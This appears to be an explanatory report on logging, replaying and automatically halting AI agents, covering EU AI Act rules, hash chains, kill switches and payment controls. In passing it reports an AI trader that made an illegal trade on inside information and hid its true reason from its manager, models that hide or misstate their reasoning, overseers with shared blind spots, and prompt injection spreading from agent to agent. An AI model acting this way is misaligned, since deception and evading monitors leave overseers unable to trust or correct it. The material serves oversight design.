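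The logging standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also known as prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. It has clauses on log storage, retention, protection and privacy. It also sets requirements for how an organisation decides which events to log, so even the final version may leave each company to draw up its own list. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also unfinished in June. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the international standard includes an information model for logged events. This could bring different companies' logs closer to a common structure.

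### What the rules leave open

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the logged events need only be relevant to the Act's purposes. One of these purposes is "traceability". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reports that the word appears only once in the article and is not defined anywhere.

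Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant and logs only "application 4417 processed, 10:00". The entry automatically records an event, but it doesn't show what the system read or why it rejected the applicant. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless for human oversight, which Article 14 requires separately.

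*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that more detailed logs can miss many serious failures. Companies typically record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but these failures arise in the interaction between people and the system, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result.

Financial rules don't fill the gap. Ren and colleagues compared about a dozen laws, guidelines and other supervisory texts from the US, UK, EU and Canada. They found that none prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions. The main US guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, leaves agents out. Record-keeping rules for brokers cover the firm's books but don't specify whether the firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning.

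Researchers haven't produced a complete format either. Ren and colleagues looked for studies of trading agents that recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intent behind each order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. None recorded all five, and the closest recorded three.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability, rather than particular designs, which lets companies adapt as agents change. Leaving the format open works reasonably well inside one company. But when a task passes between companies, an investigator needs a field that both have recorded to match their records, as regulators learned before they built the CAT.

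### A sample record for two agents

Suppose a hospital uses agent A to shortlist nurses. Agent A queries agent B, run by a background-check company, to check whether an applicant's licence is valid. Agent B looks up the licence on a public register and reports that it has expired, so agent A leaves the applicant off the shortlist. The applicant had renewed the licence the day before, but the register did not yet show the renewal.

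The table shows one record from each company's log. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

| Field | Agent A requests a check | Agent B checks the register |
|---|---|---|
| Action ID | A102 | B311 |
| Parent task | T1, shortlist for a nursing post | A102 |
| Agent identity | Hospital's recruitment agent, session 7 | Checking company's agent, session 52 |
| Principal | Recruitment manager | Hospital, through agent A |
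| Permission | May request licence checks | May read the public register |
| Model version | Model X, version 3.1 | Model Y, version 2.4 |
| Input | Application 4417 | Licence number from A102 |
| Tool call | Send the licence number to agent B | Open the register's page for that number |
| Result | Agent B accepts the request | Page shows "expired 31 May"; copy saved |
| Time | 2 June, 10:00:00 | 2 June, 10:00:03 |

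The applicant complains in July. An investigator finds A102 in the hospital's log, searches the other company's log for the same ID and finds B311. The saved page shows that agent B read the register correctly, so the error came from the register's late update. Without the saved copy, the investigator would see a valid licence in the register in July and might conclude that agent B had misread the page or invented the result.

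The parent task makes this search possible. If agent B's company had recorded only its own numbers, the investigator would have to match the two logs by time. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log contains all of a decision shared by several agents. The paper proposes a protocol for tracing work between agents but does not yet specify it formally.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that each important step in a chain of agents must stay within the principal's mandate, so knowing that someone authorised the first agent isn't enough. Agent B's company may also allow it to run credit checks, but the hospital asked only about a licence. A log that contained only agent B's general permissions would make a credit check look proper.

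The harness should write these records, not the model, because a model could record a tool call that it never made. Ren and colleagues similarly propose that at every stage at least some of the evidence should come from a source the agent does not control.

Records of human approval would also be useful. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which logs of security-critical actions include the approver, the time, the action's details and the outcome. The log should also preserve what the approver could see. At Citigroup, a record that the trader had checked the basket's value would have been misleading unless it included the faulty number shown on the screen.

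An audit trail may need to record how an agent uses its memory. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a falsified headline about the chipmaker Nvidia on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. A log of the day 5 order alone would not contain the headline. If the log also recorded each time the agent wrote to or read from its memory, a reviewer could trace the order back to the headline and then find every other purchase that relied on it.

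### Telemetry, identifiers and incident files

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already covers part of the sample record. It divides a task into "spans", each with a start time, an end time, its own ID and the ID of the span that started it. Its conventions for AI define spans for agents and for tool calls, so A102 and B311 would fit as parent and child spans. But engineers designed these conventions for operating agents and fixing faults, and a company would have to add its own fields for details such as the hospital's mandate. Ren and colleagues note that the conventions also lack fields for the date to which an input applies and the intent behind an order.

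Failures can be hard to diagnose even with good telemetry. On a benchmark of failed tasks involving several agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Identifiers help people who have no access to the log. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would be linked to information that others could look up, which might include whom to contact if the system malfunctions. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan co-wrote the same year, combines identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. If the false murder tip had carried an identifier, the Philadelphia police could have learned that it came from an AI agent without waiting for Anthropic to search its transcripts. But an identifier doesn't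 record what the agent did, and an operator who wants to hide an agent can leave the identifier off.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, divides the causes of incidents into those in the system itself, such as its training data; those in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions on a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. In the case of the nurse's application, the two records show that the register's page was out of date, but only information about the tool, specifically the register's update schedule, would explain why and whether other applicants might have had the same problem.

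### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it undetected. US brokers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate the original of any changed or deleted record.

A hash chain is another way to expose changes. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but even a tiny change gives a different one. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

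**h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)**

Here h(i) is the fingerprint after record i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose each record is a number, h(0) is 0, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. Someone later changes the second record from 45 to 46.

| Record number | Original record | Original fingerprint | Altered record | New fingerprint |
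|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 7 | 38 | 7 | 87 |

An auditor who had kept only the final fingerprint, 38, would know the log had changed. This simple function is easy to cheat, because changing the third record from 30 to 23 as well would bring the final fingerprint back to 38. Real hash functions are designed so that nobody can find such a compensating change in practice.

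The auditor's separate copy is essential because an owner who controls both the records and the fingerprints can change a record, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. The owner should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If the hospital did this every hour, it could rewrite up to an hour of recent records undetected, but nothing older.

| What happens to the log | Does a check against the outsider's fingerprint expose it? |
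|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes, inserts or reorders earlier records | Yes |
| Someone deletes or edits records made since the last fingerprint was sent | No |
| The software records a false result from the start | No |
| The software never records an event | No |

The hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, because the fingerprints are computed only from the records in the log. If agent B visits the register twice but logs only one visit, the fingerprints will still be valid. A hash chain would not have revealed JPMorgan's missing orders either, since they never entered the surveillance system.

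Only a separate source can reveal such a gap. The register's web server may have recorded both visits, and the hospital's log should contain every request it sent to agent B's company. Comparing the daily counts in the hospital's and company's logs, as JPMorgan could have done with its own records, would show whether any requests were missing from the company's log. Agent B's company could also return a digitally signed receipt for each request, so it could not later deny receiving it. None of this would help with an action that only the agent's own computer could have recorded.

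### Rerunning an agent's decision

Investigators can use saved inputs to rerun an agent's decision. Conventional trading programs usually produce the same output if nothing has changed, but a language model often picks each word partly at random from several likely ones, which is called sampling. A different word early in the task can lead to a different tool call later.

Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. The most advanced models were 50% to 96% repeatable. Some smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so a company should not choose an agent for repeatability alone.

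A single replay is therefore weak evidence. If agent A shortlists the nurse the second time, the log of the original rejection may still be accurate. A hundred replays would better indicate how typical that rejection was. It was typical if agent A rejected the nurse in 97 of them, and unusual if it did so in only three, though it may still have happened.

The model may also have changed, because suppliers update models that run on their own servers, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old versions. The log should identify the exact version, instructions and sampling settings, but these details are of limited use if the supplier no longer offers that version. A hospital could ask its supplier to keep old versions available for as long as the hospital keeps the logs.

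Websites change too. If agent B visited the register again in July, it would see a valid licence and would rightly give a different answer. A replay should therefore use the saved page. This also avoids repeating actions with real effects, such as submitting another false tip to the police. The method fails if the agent opens a page that it did not open originally, because there is no saved copy.

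Despite these limits, replay can test causes in a way that financial investigators could not after the flash crash. If the model has not changed, the investigator could run agent A 100 times with the original answer, "expired", and 100 times with "valid". If it rejected the nurse in 97 runs of the first set and 4 of the second, the answer about the licence clearly affected the decision. If it rejected the nurse about equally often in both, something else in the application was probably responsible.

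Companies can't yet promise this for every decision. Yiannis Antoniou, who runs the AI consultancy Lydatum, told A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows* that firms can audit a particular run of an agent but have no guarantee that the agent would do the same thing again. He doubts that anyone can solve this completely.

### Why written reasoning is incomplete

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include this text. Investigators of the flash crash had nothing similar for most of the trading programs. But the text does not record the calculation that produced the action, so it may omit something that influenced the action or include a reason that had no effect on it.

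Ren and colleagues review several examples. In one, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs it made the illegal trade, and it seldom told its manager the true reason. In tests on financial classification, models' explanations of which information mattered did not match what changed their answers. In a study of pricing agents, the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level, so faithful reasoning does not guarantee good conduct.

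The problem may be getting worse. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still considers visible reasoning useful, because other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

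A company should therefore keep the text but check it against other records. Suppose agent A wrote "rejected because the licence has expired". If it still rejected the nurse in most replays with a valid licence, the explanation would be incomplete at best. The investigator could then vary other parts of the application, such as the applicant's age, to find out what changes the result, and could use the written reasoning to decide which of these tests to run first.

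### Privacy, storage and access

A log detailed enough to reconstruct the decision contains much of the nurse's application. A-Team Insight notes that such logs need masking, access controls and retention rules. Masking replaces personal details with codes, as the CAT does with customers' names. Agent logs are harder to mask because personal details can appear anywhere in a document or web page, whereas trading records keep them in known fields.

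Privacy law may also require the hospital to delete data that a hash chain seems to make permanent. The hospital could store the application separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting the application leaves the chain intact. It should calculate the fingerprint from the application and a long random number, and store and delete the two together. Without this number, someone could guess a short entry such as "expired" and confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint. After the deletion, an investigator could still see that an action took place but could no longer replay it.

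Storage need not be expensive. The 8,300 coding agents in the earlier example would make 10 million tool calls a day. If a basic record took 2 kilobytes, a day's records would fill 20 gigabytes. With full copies of pages and documents, at an assumed 200 kilobytes per call, they would fill 2 terabytes a day, or about 366 terabytes over six months. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing six months of full records would cost about $7,300 a month, less than a dollar per agent.

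Storage can cost several times more if the log is poorly designed. An agent often sends its whole history to the model again at each step. If each of ten steps adds 20 kilobytes, saving the full history every time takes 1,100 kilobytes, compared with 200 for saving only the additions. Searching the logs is likely to cost more than storing them, especially if another AI model has to read each one, as in Anthropic's review of 481 million transcripts.

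Access to the logs is a harder question than their cost. The hospital's engineers need tool calls and error messages but rarely applicants' names. An investigator may need every record about one applicant and none about the others. The agents should be able to add records but not change them. Article 26 requires the hospital to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system but does not give them a right to read the system's logs. Data protection law may still entitle them to their own data.

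Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep sensitive material and make it available to incident investigators on request. Someone outside the company could then check its account without the material being published. When two companies share a task, each may be reluctant to show the other its prompts or customer data, but the investigator needs records from both. In its contract, the hospital could require agent B's company to record the hospital's task IDs, keep its logs for as long as the hospital keeps its own, and hand over the relevant records within a few days of a complaint.

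## Proposals for stopping AI agents automatically

Logs help investigators work out what an AI agent did, but by the time they read them, the agent may already have sent money or deleted files. Several researchers and regulators therefore propose software that blocks or halts agents without waiting for a person. The Bank of England is studying whether financial markets need similar software for AI trading agents. Its work is at an early stage, and the most detailed evidence so far comes from an academic simulation.

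### The Bank of England's study of herding

The Bank is concerned about herding, in which many agents make the same trade at the same time. Suppose 200 investment firms use the same language model in their agents, and every agent reads that an airline is close to bankruptcy. One agent can sell $5 million of the airline's shares without much effect. If all 200 try to sell that much within a minute, the $1 billion of orders makes the price collapse, and the agents may treat the fall as further bad news. Each firm's pre-trade controls would let the sales through, because no single order is unusual.

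The herding research is separate from the Bank's broader scenario analysis of AI, which covers how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and the main financial markets. For herding, the Bank and its foreign partners are using simulations to find out when AI trading agents would act alike and make a crisis worse. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, described both to a parliamentary committee in April 2026, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

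The simulations are part of Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched it on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers that use language models with others that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, and plan to test possible interventions. BIS lists the project as ongoing and plans a proof-of-concept report, but neither BIS nor the Bank of England appears to have published any results. Logos concerns how managers divide money among investments, so its findings may not apply directly to agents that trade within seconds.

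In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) discussed possible remedies. One is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. Another is a guardrail similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented the guardrail as a question for research and did not specify what would trigger it or who would control it.

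A circuit breaker would stop the agents, but also the people and conventional programs that might buy while the agents were selling. Agents that knew the trigger might also rush to sell before it was reached, as the magnet effect predicts. A kill switch for agents alone would leave other buyers in the market. To use it, the exchange would need to know which orders came from agents. Robinhood's special accounts would make this fairly easy, but a trader who copied an agent's recommendations by hand would look like any other customer.

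Bank officials have since become more insistent. In September, Governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buy and sell orders (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall had already argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and outside human oversight with a kill switch (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

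This is mostly a future risk. Breeden said in June that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

### Four hundred agents and one fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests herding more directly, using a simulation. The researchers first gave three language models a holding in one stock and recorded how each reacted to news and price changes. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

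The researchers then created hundreds of simulated agents that copied the models' earlier decisions, and let them trade with each other and with conventional traders. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. A second experiment, without fake news, began with a crash the size of the one in 2010 and added 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell. The agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%.

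The US trading pause for individual stocks did not start in any of 300 simulation runs with a fake headline. One possible reason is that a stock must normally spend 15 seconds at its price limit before the pause begins, so a very fast fall may be over by then. Two other controls removed both effects under 15 variations of the simulation: freezing the agents' orders without consulting the language model, and enforcing a hard limit on losses outside the model.

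A loss limit that stops an agent from trading reduces selling, but one that sells the agent's shares, as a stop-loss order does, can add to it.

The figure of 400 depends on how many shares the agents hold compared with other traders, so it can't be taken as a danger level for real markets. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026, but most probably hold too little to move a large company's share price. Real agents also have different owners, instructions and models, which might make them less alike than the simulated ones.

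Different models may not provide much variety, though. One earlier study that the paper reviews found that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In another, traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

### Controls missing from published trading agents

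The same paper audits 15 academic designs for trading agents. Two experts rated each published description on whether the agent could foresee a crash, react quickly, contain its losses and recover. They also rated the agent's protection against false information and attacks, and whether a compromised agent could harm the wider market. Seven of the designs had public code, which the researchers compared with the descriptions.

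| Control | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| A halt that does not wait for the language model | None of the 15 papers describes one |
| Checking both where news came from and whether other sources confirm it | None of the 15 papers describes both |
| A loss or position limit outside the language model | None of the 7 code releases enforces one |
| A sandbox, which isolates code written by the model from the rest of the computer | Missing in 2 releases that run such code |
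| All components described in the paper or documentation | At least one missing in 4 of the 7 releases |

The ratings involve some judgement. For the seven designs with public code, ratings based on the code matched those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases, with differences in both directions. The researchers also had a language model rate the papers, and its ratings differed from the experts' 53% of the time. But the most important findings are about controls that are missing altogether, and it is easier to establish that a control is missing than to judge its exact quality.

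It is less clear how much the gaps matter in practice. None of the seven releases contains code that sends orders to a market, so a developer would have to add that part and might also add limits. The broker's own controls would apply too. They would catch an order too large for the account, but probably not an ordinary sale prompted by a fake headline. The paper also points out that developers copy published designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The problem may extend beyond academic projects. In a survey the paper cites by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

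### Automated overseers before people

The controls that worked in the simulation did not need a language model, but a fixed rule can only test conditions that somebody has written down. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layered scheme for less predictable cases. Automated overseers would check agents' actions first, and people would handle the cases they escalated. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, is about markets in which agents negotiate and trade with each other. It argues that guardrails must be set up in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and live human oversight will often be impossible.

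If a company's agents make 2,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 67 hours, which is more than eight people can do in a working day. If an automated overseer clears 99% of the payments and escalates the other 20, one person can check those in 40 minutes.

The saving is only worthwhile if the overseer picks the right 20 payments. If five of the 2,000 are fraudulent and the overseer clears two, the reviewer never sees those two. The company could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of cleared payments. But a daily sample of 20 would include one of the two frauds only about once in 50 days, so the company would also need to test the overseer with fake invoices.

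Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If prices in an agent market collapsed, the losses would then be less likely to spread to the rest of the economy. They accept that the separation can't be complete, because an agent that could never affect the outside world would be useless.

### Which actions somebody can undo

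How strictly a company controls each action should depend mainly on whether somebody can undo it, and for how long.

| Can anyone undo it? | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, from a saved copy | Changing a draft contract | Let the agent act, and keep earlier versions |
| Yes, until a deadline | Scheduling a payment for tomorrow | Let the agent act, and check before the deadline |
| Only with someone else's help | Buying goods that the seller may take back | Limit the amount and monitor purchases |
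| No | Sending a customer's records to a stranger | Check before the action, and ask a person if the check is inconclusive |

The same command can belong in different rows at different companies. Deleting a database is reversible if there is a recent backup, as there was at Replit. A company can also sometimes move an action up the table. For example, an email system that waits ten minutes before sending an agent's messages gives software or staff time to cancel them.

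Classifying actions one at a time can miss the combined effect of many reversible actions. Changing one price in an online shop is reversible. If an agent changes 5,000 prices and customers place orders before anyone notices, the company can restore the old prices but may have to honour the orders.

### A payment agent and a fraudster

A furniture company uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices. A fraudster sends it 30 forged invoices for $900 each, with instructions to pay them into a new bank account. From 10:01, the agent processes one a minute. Six tools could limit the damage:

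- **Action gate:** Before the agent's payment request reaches the bank, separate software compares the receiving account with a list of approved ones. If the account is missing, the software holds the payment and asks an employee.
- **Spending and rate limits:** The software adds up the agent's payments and refuses any above $5,000, or more than 20 in an hour.
- **Live monitor:** A program looks for patterns across payments. Here, five payments in an hour to a recently added account cause it to halt the agent.
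- **Revoked credential:** A credential is a digital key that tells the bank the agent may make payments. The monitor instructs the bank to stop accepting it.
- **Isolation:** The monitor cuts the agent's connections to other systems but leaves its memory and files intact for investigators. This also stops work that doesn't use the bank credential, such as emailing suppliers.
- **Rollback:** The company cancels payments that the bank has not yet sent, asks for the return of those it has, and restores any records that the agent changed.

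The gate would stop all 30 payments if the new account were not on the approved list. In the rest of the example, the fraudster has already persuaded an employee to add the account.

| Controls that work | Payments sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $27,000 |
| Rate limit, and staff notice within the hour | 20 | $18,000 |
| Monitor, but the bank accepts the credential for ten more minutes | 15 | $13,500 |
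| Monitor, and the bank rejects the credential at once | 5 | $4,500 |
| Monitor, and the bank holds payments to new accounts for a day | 0 | $0 |

The $5,000 limit makes no difference because each invoice is for $900. The rate limit only delays the last ten payments. If nobody noticed within the hour, the agent would make them in the next hour.

Revoking a credential may not take effect immediately. Some services check with the issuer each time an agent uses a credential, so they reject a revoked one at once. Others accept a credential until it expires, which makes each use faster and works even if the issuer is offline. In this case, the ten-minute delay would triple the loss. The company should ask each service how quickly it stops accepting a revoked credential, and test the answer.

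The one-day hold works best because it makes the payments reversible. The monitor still has to detect the fraud, but it has a day to do so. However, every genuine new supplier waits an extra day for its first payments.

### The argument over human approval

The furniture company could instead have a person approve every payment. *Illusion of Control*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS, argues that such oversight is fragile because people cannot keep up with fast automated systems. It draws on cognitive science and on cases such as Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash. The paper recommends circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, limits set on models before they are used, and agents that monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to people.

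The Knight Capital case supports only part of this argument. It shows that people are poor at diagnosing a fault while losses mount. But a person could still have usefully pressed a stop button, because disconnecting the router early would have prevented most of the loss.

Self-monitoring is the weakest of the paper's recommendations. An agent that wrongly classifies a payment as legitimate has no reason to escalate it, so the company needs at least one check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

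The law is more compatible with automated oversight than the dispute suggests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

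Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could therefore combine automatic gates with staff who can halt the system. Oversight has to be effective, so it is doubtful that a stop button alone would comply if the system did most of its harm before anyone could press it.

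FINRA's 2026 oversight report for US brokers likewise lists agents that act without human approval as a risk, but it leaves firms to consider where a "human in the loop" belongs. It also suggests limits on what agents can do. Breeden went further in June, saying that relying on a person for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which actions need a person's approval. Approval makes sense when an action is rare, serious and able to wait. For example, a director can spend an hour on an agent's proposal to sign a five-year lease. Approval makes much less sense for 2,000 routine payments, because reviewers will probably approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do.

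### Decisions people can make in advance

People can make many of the important decisions before an agent starts work. At the furniture company, the finance manager can decide which accounts the agent may pay, how much it may spend, what should stop it and who may restart it. Unlike a reviewer with a queue of requests, the manager has time to consult the bank or look at last year's payments.

Decisions made in advance go out of date. A $5,000 limit may be sensible in March and too low in November, when the company orders stock for Christmas. If staff raise it to $50,000 and forget to lower it, they repeat Citigroup's mistake with its price threshold. A temporary increase should therefore expire automatically on a date staff choose when they raise the limit.

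People also cannot foresee every situation. The company's rules might cover new bank accounts but not an invoice for goods that a supplier never delivered. A sensible default is for the agent to stop and ask when no rule applies, although this requires it to recognise that the case is new. Staff can also practise a shutdown with a harmless test agent, timing how long each service takes to respond and checking that someone answers the alert at night.

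### Halting agents without a common exchange

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone who uses it, but no equivalent exists for AI agents. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests using payment networks instead. If agents rely on companies such as Visa and Stripe, cutting off the agents' access to those networks could work as a kill switch. The post proposes a separate tier of the financial system for agents, so that people would keep control of their own finances. Its rules could include mandatory registration. The post argues that enforcement can be imperfect as long as it is centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult.

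This would work well for the furniture company's agent, whose harmful actions were payments. It would not have stopped the false murder tip or the deletion of Replit's database, neither of which required a payment. The post's claim that agents without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" is therefore too strong. An agent might also use its owner's ordinary bank account, and the payment network would then have to work out whether a person or an agent had sent each payment.

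Cloud providers and language model suppliers could also cut off agents. A model supplier can stop answering an agent's requests, which would halt most agents within one step. But one supplier may serve thousands of companies, so it would need to identify the faulty agent to avoid stopping all the others. It also could not stop an agent that ran a downloaded model on its owner's computer.

### Half-finished tasks and false stops

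Halting an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's savings from one fund to another. It sells $50,000 of the first fund, and a monitor halts it before it buys the second. If the second fund rises by 3% before someone restarts the agent, the customer needs another $1,500 to buy as many units as they could have bought before the halt.

One remedy is to divide tasks into stages and let the agent stop only between them. Here the agent would complete the purchase before halting, which would make things worse if it had chosen the wrong fund. The company therefore has to decide, for each kind of task, whether a halted agent should finish the current stage, reverse it or freeze everything for a person to examine. Freezing is the simplest to build and often the safest for payments, but it can be the most harmful option for an agent that manages investments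 or controls equipment.

False stops are also more of a problem for agents than for single orders, because a long task gives the monitor many chances to make a mistake. If the monitor wrongly stops a share *f* of proper actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it interrupts a proper task of *n* actions is:

**chance of a false stop = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

| Actions in the task | Monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of actions | Monitor wrongly stops 0.01% of actions |
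|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

A monitor that wrongly stops one in every 1,000 proper actions would interrupt most tasks of 1,000 actions. Users who lose an afternoon's work to a false stop will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Companies can reduce the problem by checking only the actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible. At that rate, the monitor would check eight actions in a 1,000-action task. Even with the higher error rate, it would mistakenly interrupt less than 1% of tasks. It can also pause the agent and ask a person before ending the task, so a mistake wastes minutes instead of the whole afternoon.

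### Shared faults in the agent and its overseer

An automated overseer adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent or another overseer. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and the first overseer misses 100 of them. A second overseer that catches 90% of harmful actions, and makes independent mistakes, would catch about 90 of those 100 and leave ten. But if it uses a similar model and shares the first overseer's blind spot for 80 of the 100, it would catch only about 18 of the other 20, leaving 82.

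Two overseers from different companies may still make the same mistake if they read the same information. In the market simulation, all three models treated the fake headline as real. An overseer that read only that headline might judge the sale reasonable and approve it.

Varying what the overseers check helps more. A fixed limit on the size of a sale does not depend on whether the news is true. A program that looks for the company's announcement on the stock exchange's website uses information that someone forging headlines probably can't change. A language model can then examine cases that simple rules handle badly, such as whether an unusual email is abusive. If the overseer doesn't respond, the gate should hold irreversible actions instead of letting them through.

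### Authority spread over many services

A single agent may hold credentials for email, cloud storage, a payment service and a dozen websites. To stop it completely, its owner has to revoke all of them, including any that the agent created for itself. If the owner of an agent that books travel revokes its access to the payment card but forgets its login for a hotel website that lets guests pay on arrival, the agent can still book rooms there.

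A company can avoid much of this problem by keeping the credentials in one gateway. The agent sends each request to the gateway, which checks it, adds the right credential and passes it to the service. The agent never holds the credentials, so closing the gateway stops all its outside actions at once. However, a fault in the gateway would stop every agent that uses it, and an intruder there could gain access to all the services.

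The gateway cannot recall work that the agent has already given to others. If the agent has asked another company's agent to order 500 chairs, the second agent may place the order after the first has stopped. A cancellation message with the parent task's ID would help if both companies have agreed to act on such messages.

Malicious instructions can also spread from one agent to another. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in text that an agent reads, and these can include a command to repeat them in the agent's own messages. Suppose a compromised agent posts in a channel that ten others read, and each has a 12% chance of obeying. It compromises 1.2 others on average, and if each of those posts to ten new readers, the number tends to grow. With five readers, the average is 0.6 and the spread tends to die out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates from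 published attack rates that ten readers are enough for an outbreak, even with the most resistant advanced model in one benchmark. Isolating the first agent would not end such an outbreak once others had read its message. The company would have to close the channel, delete the message and check every agent that had read it.
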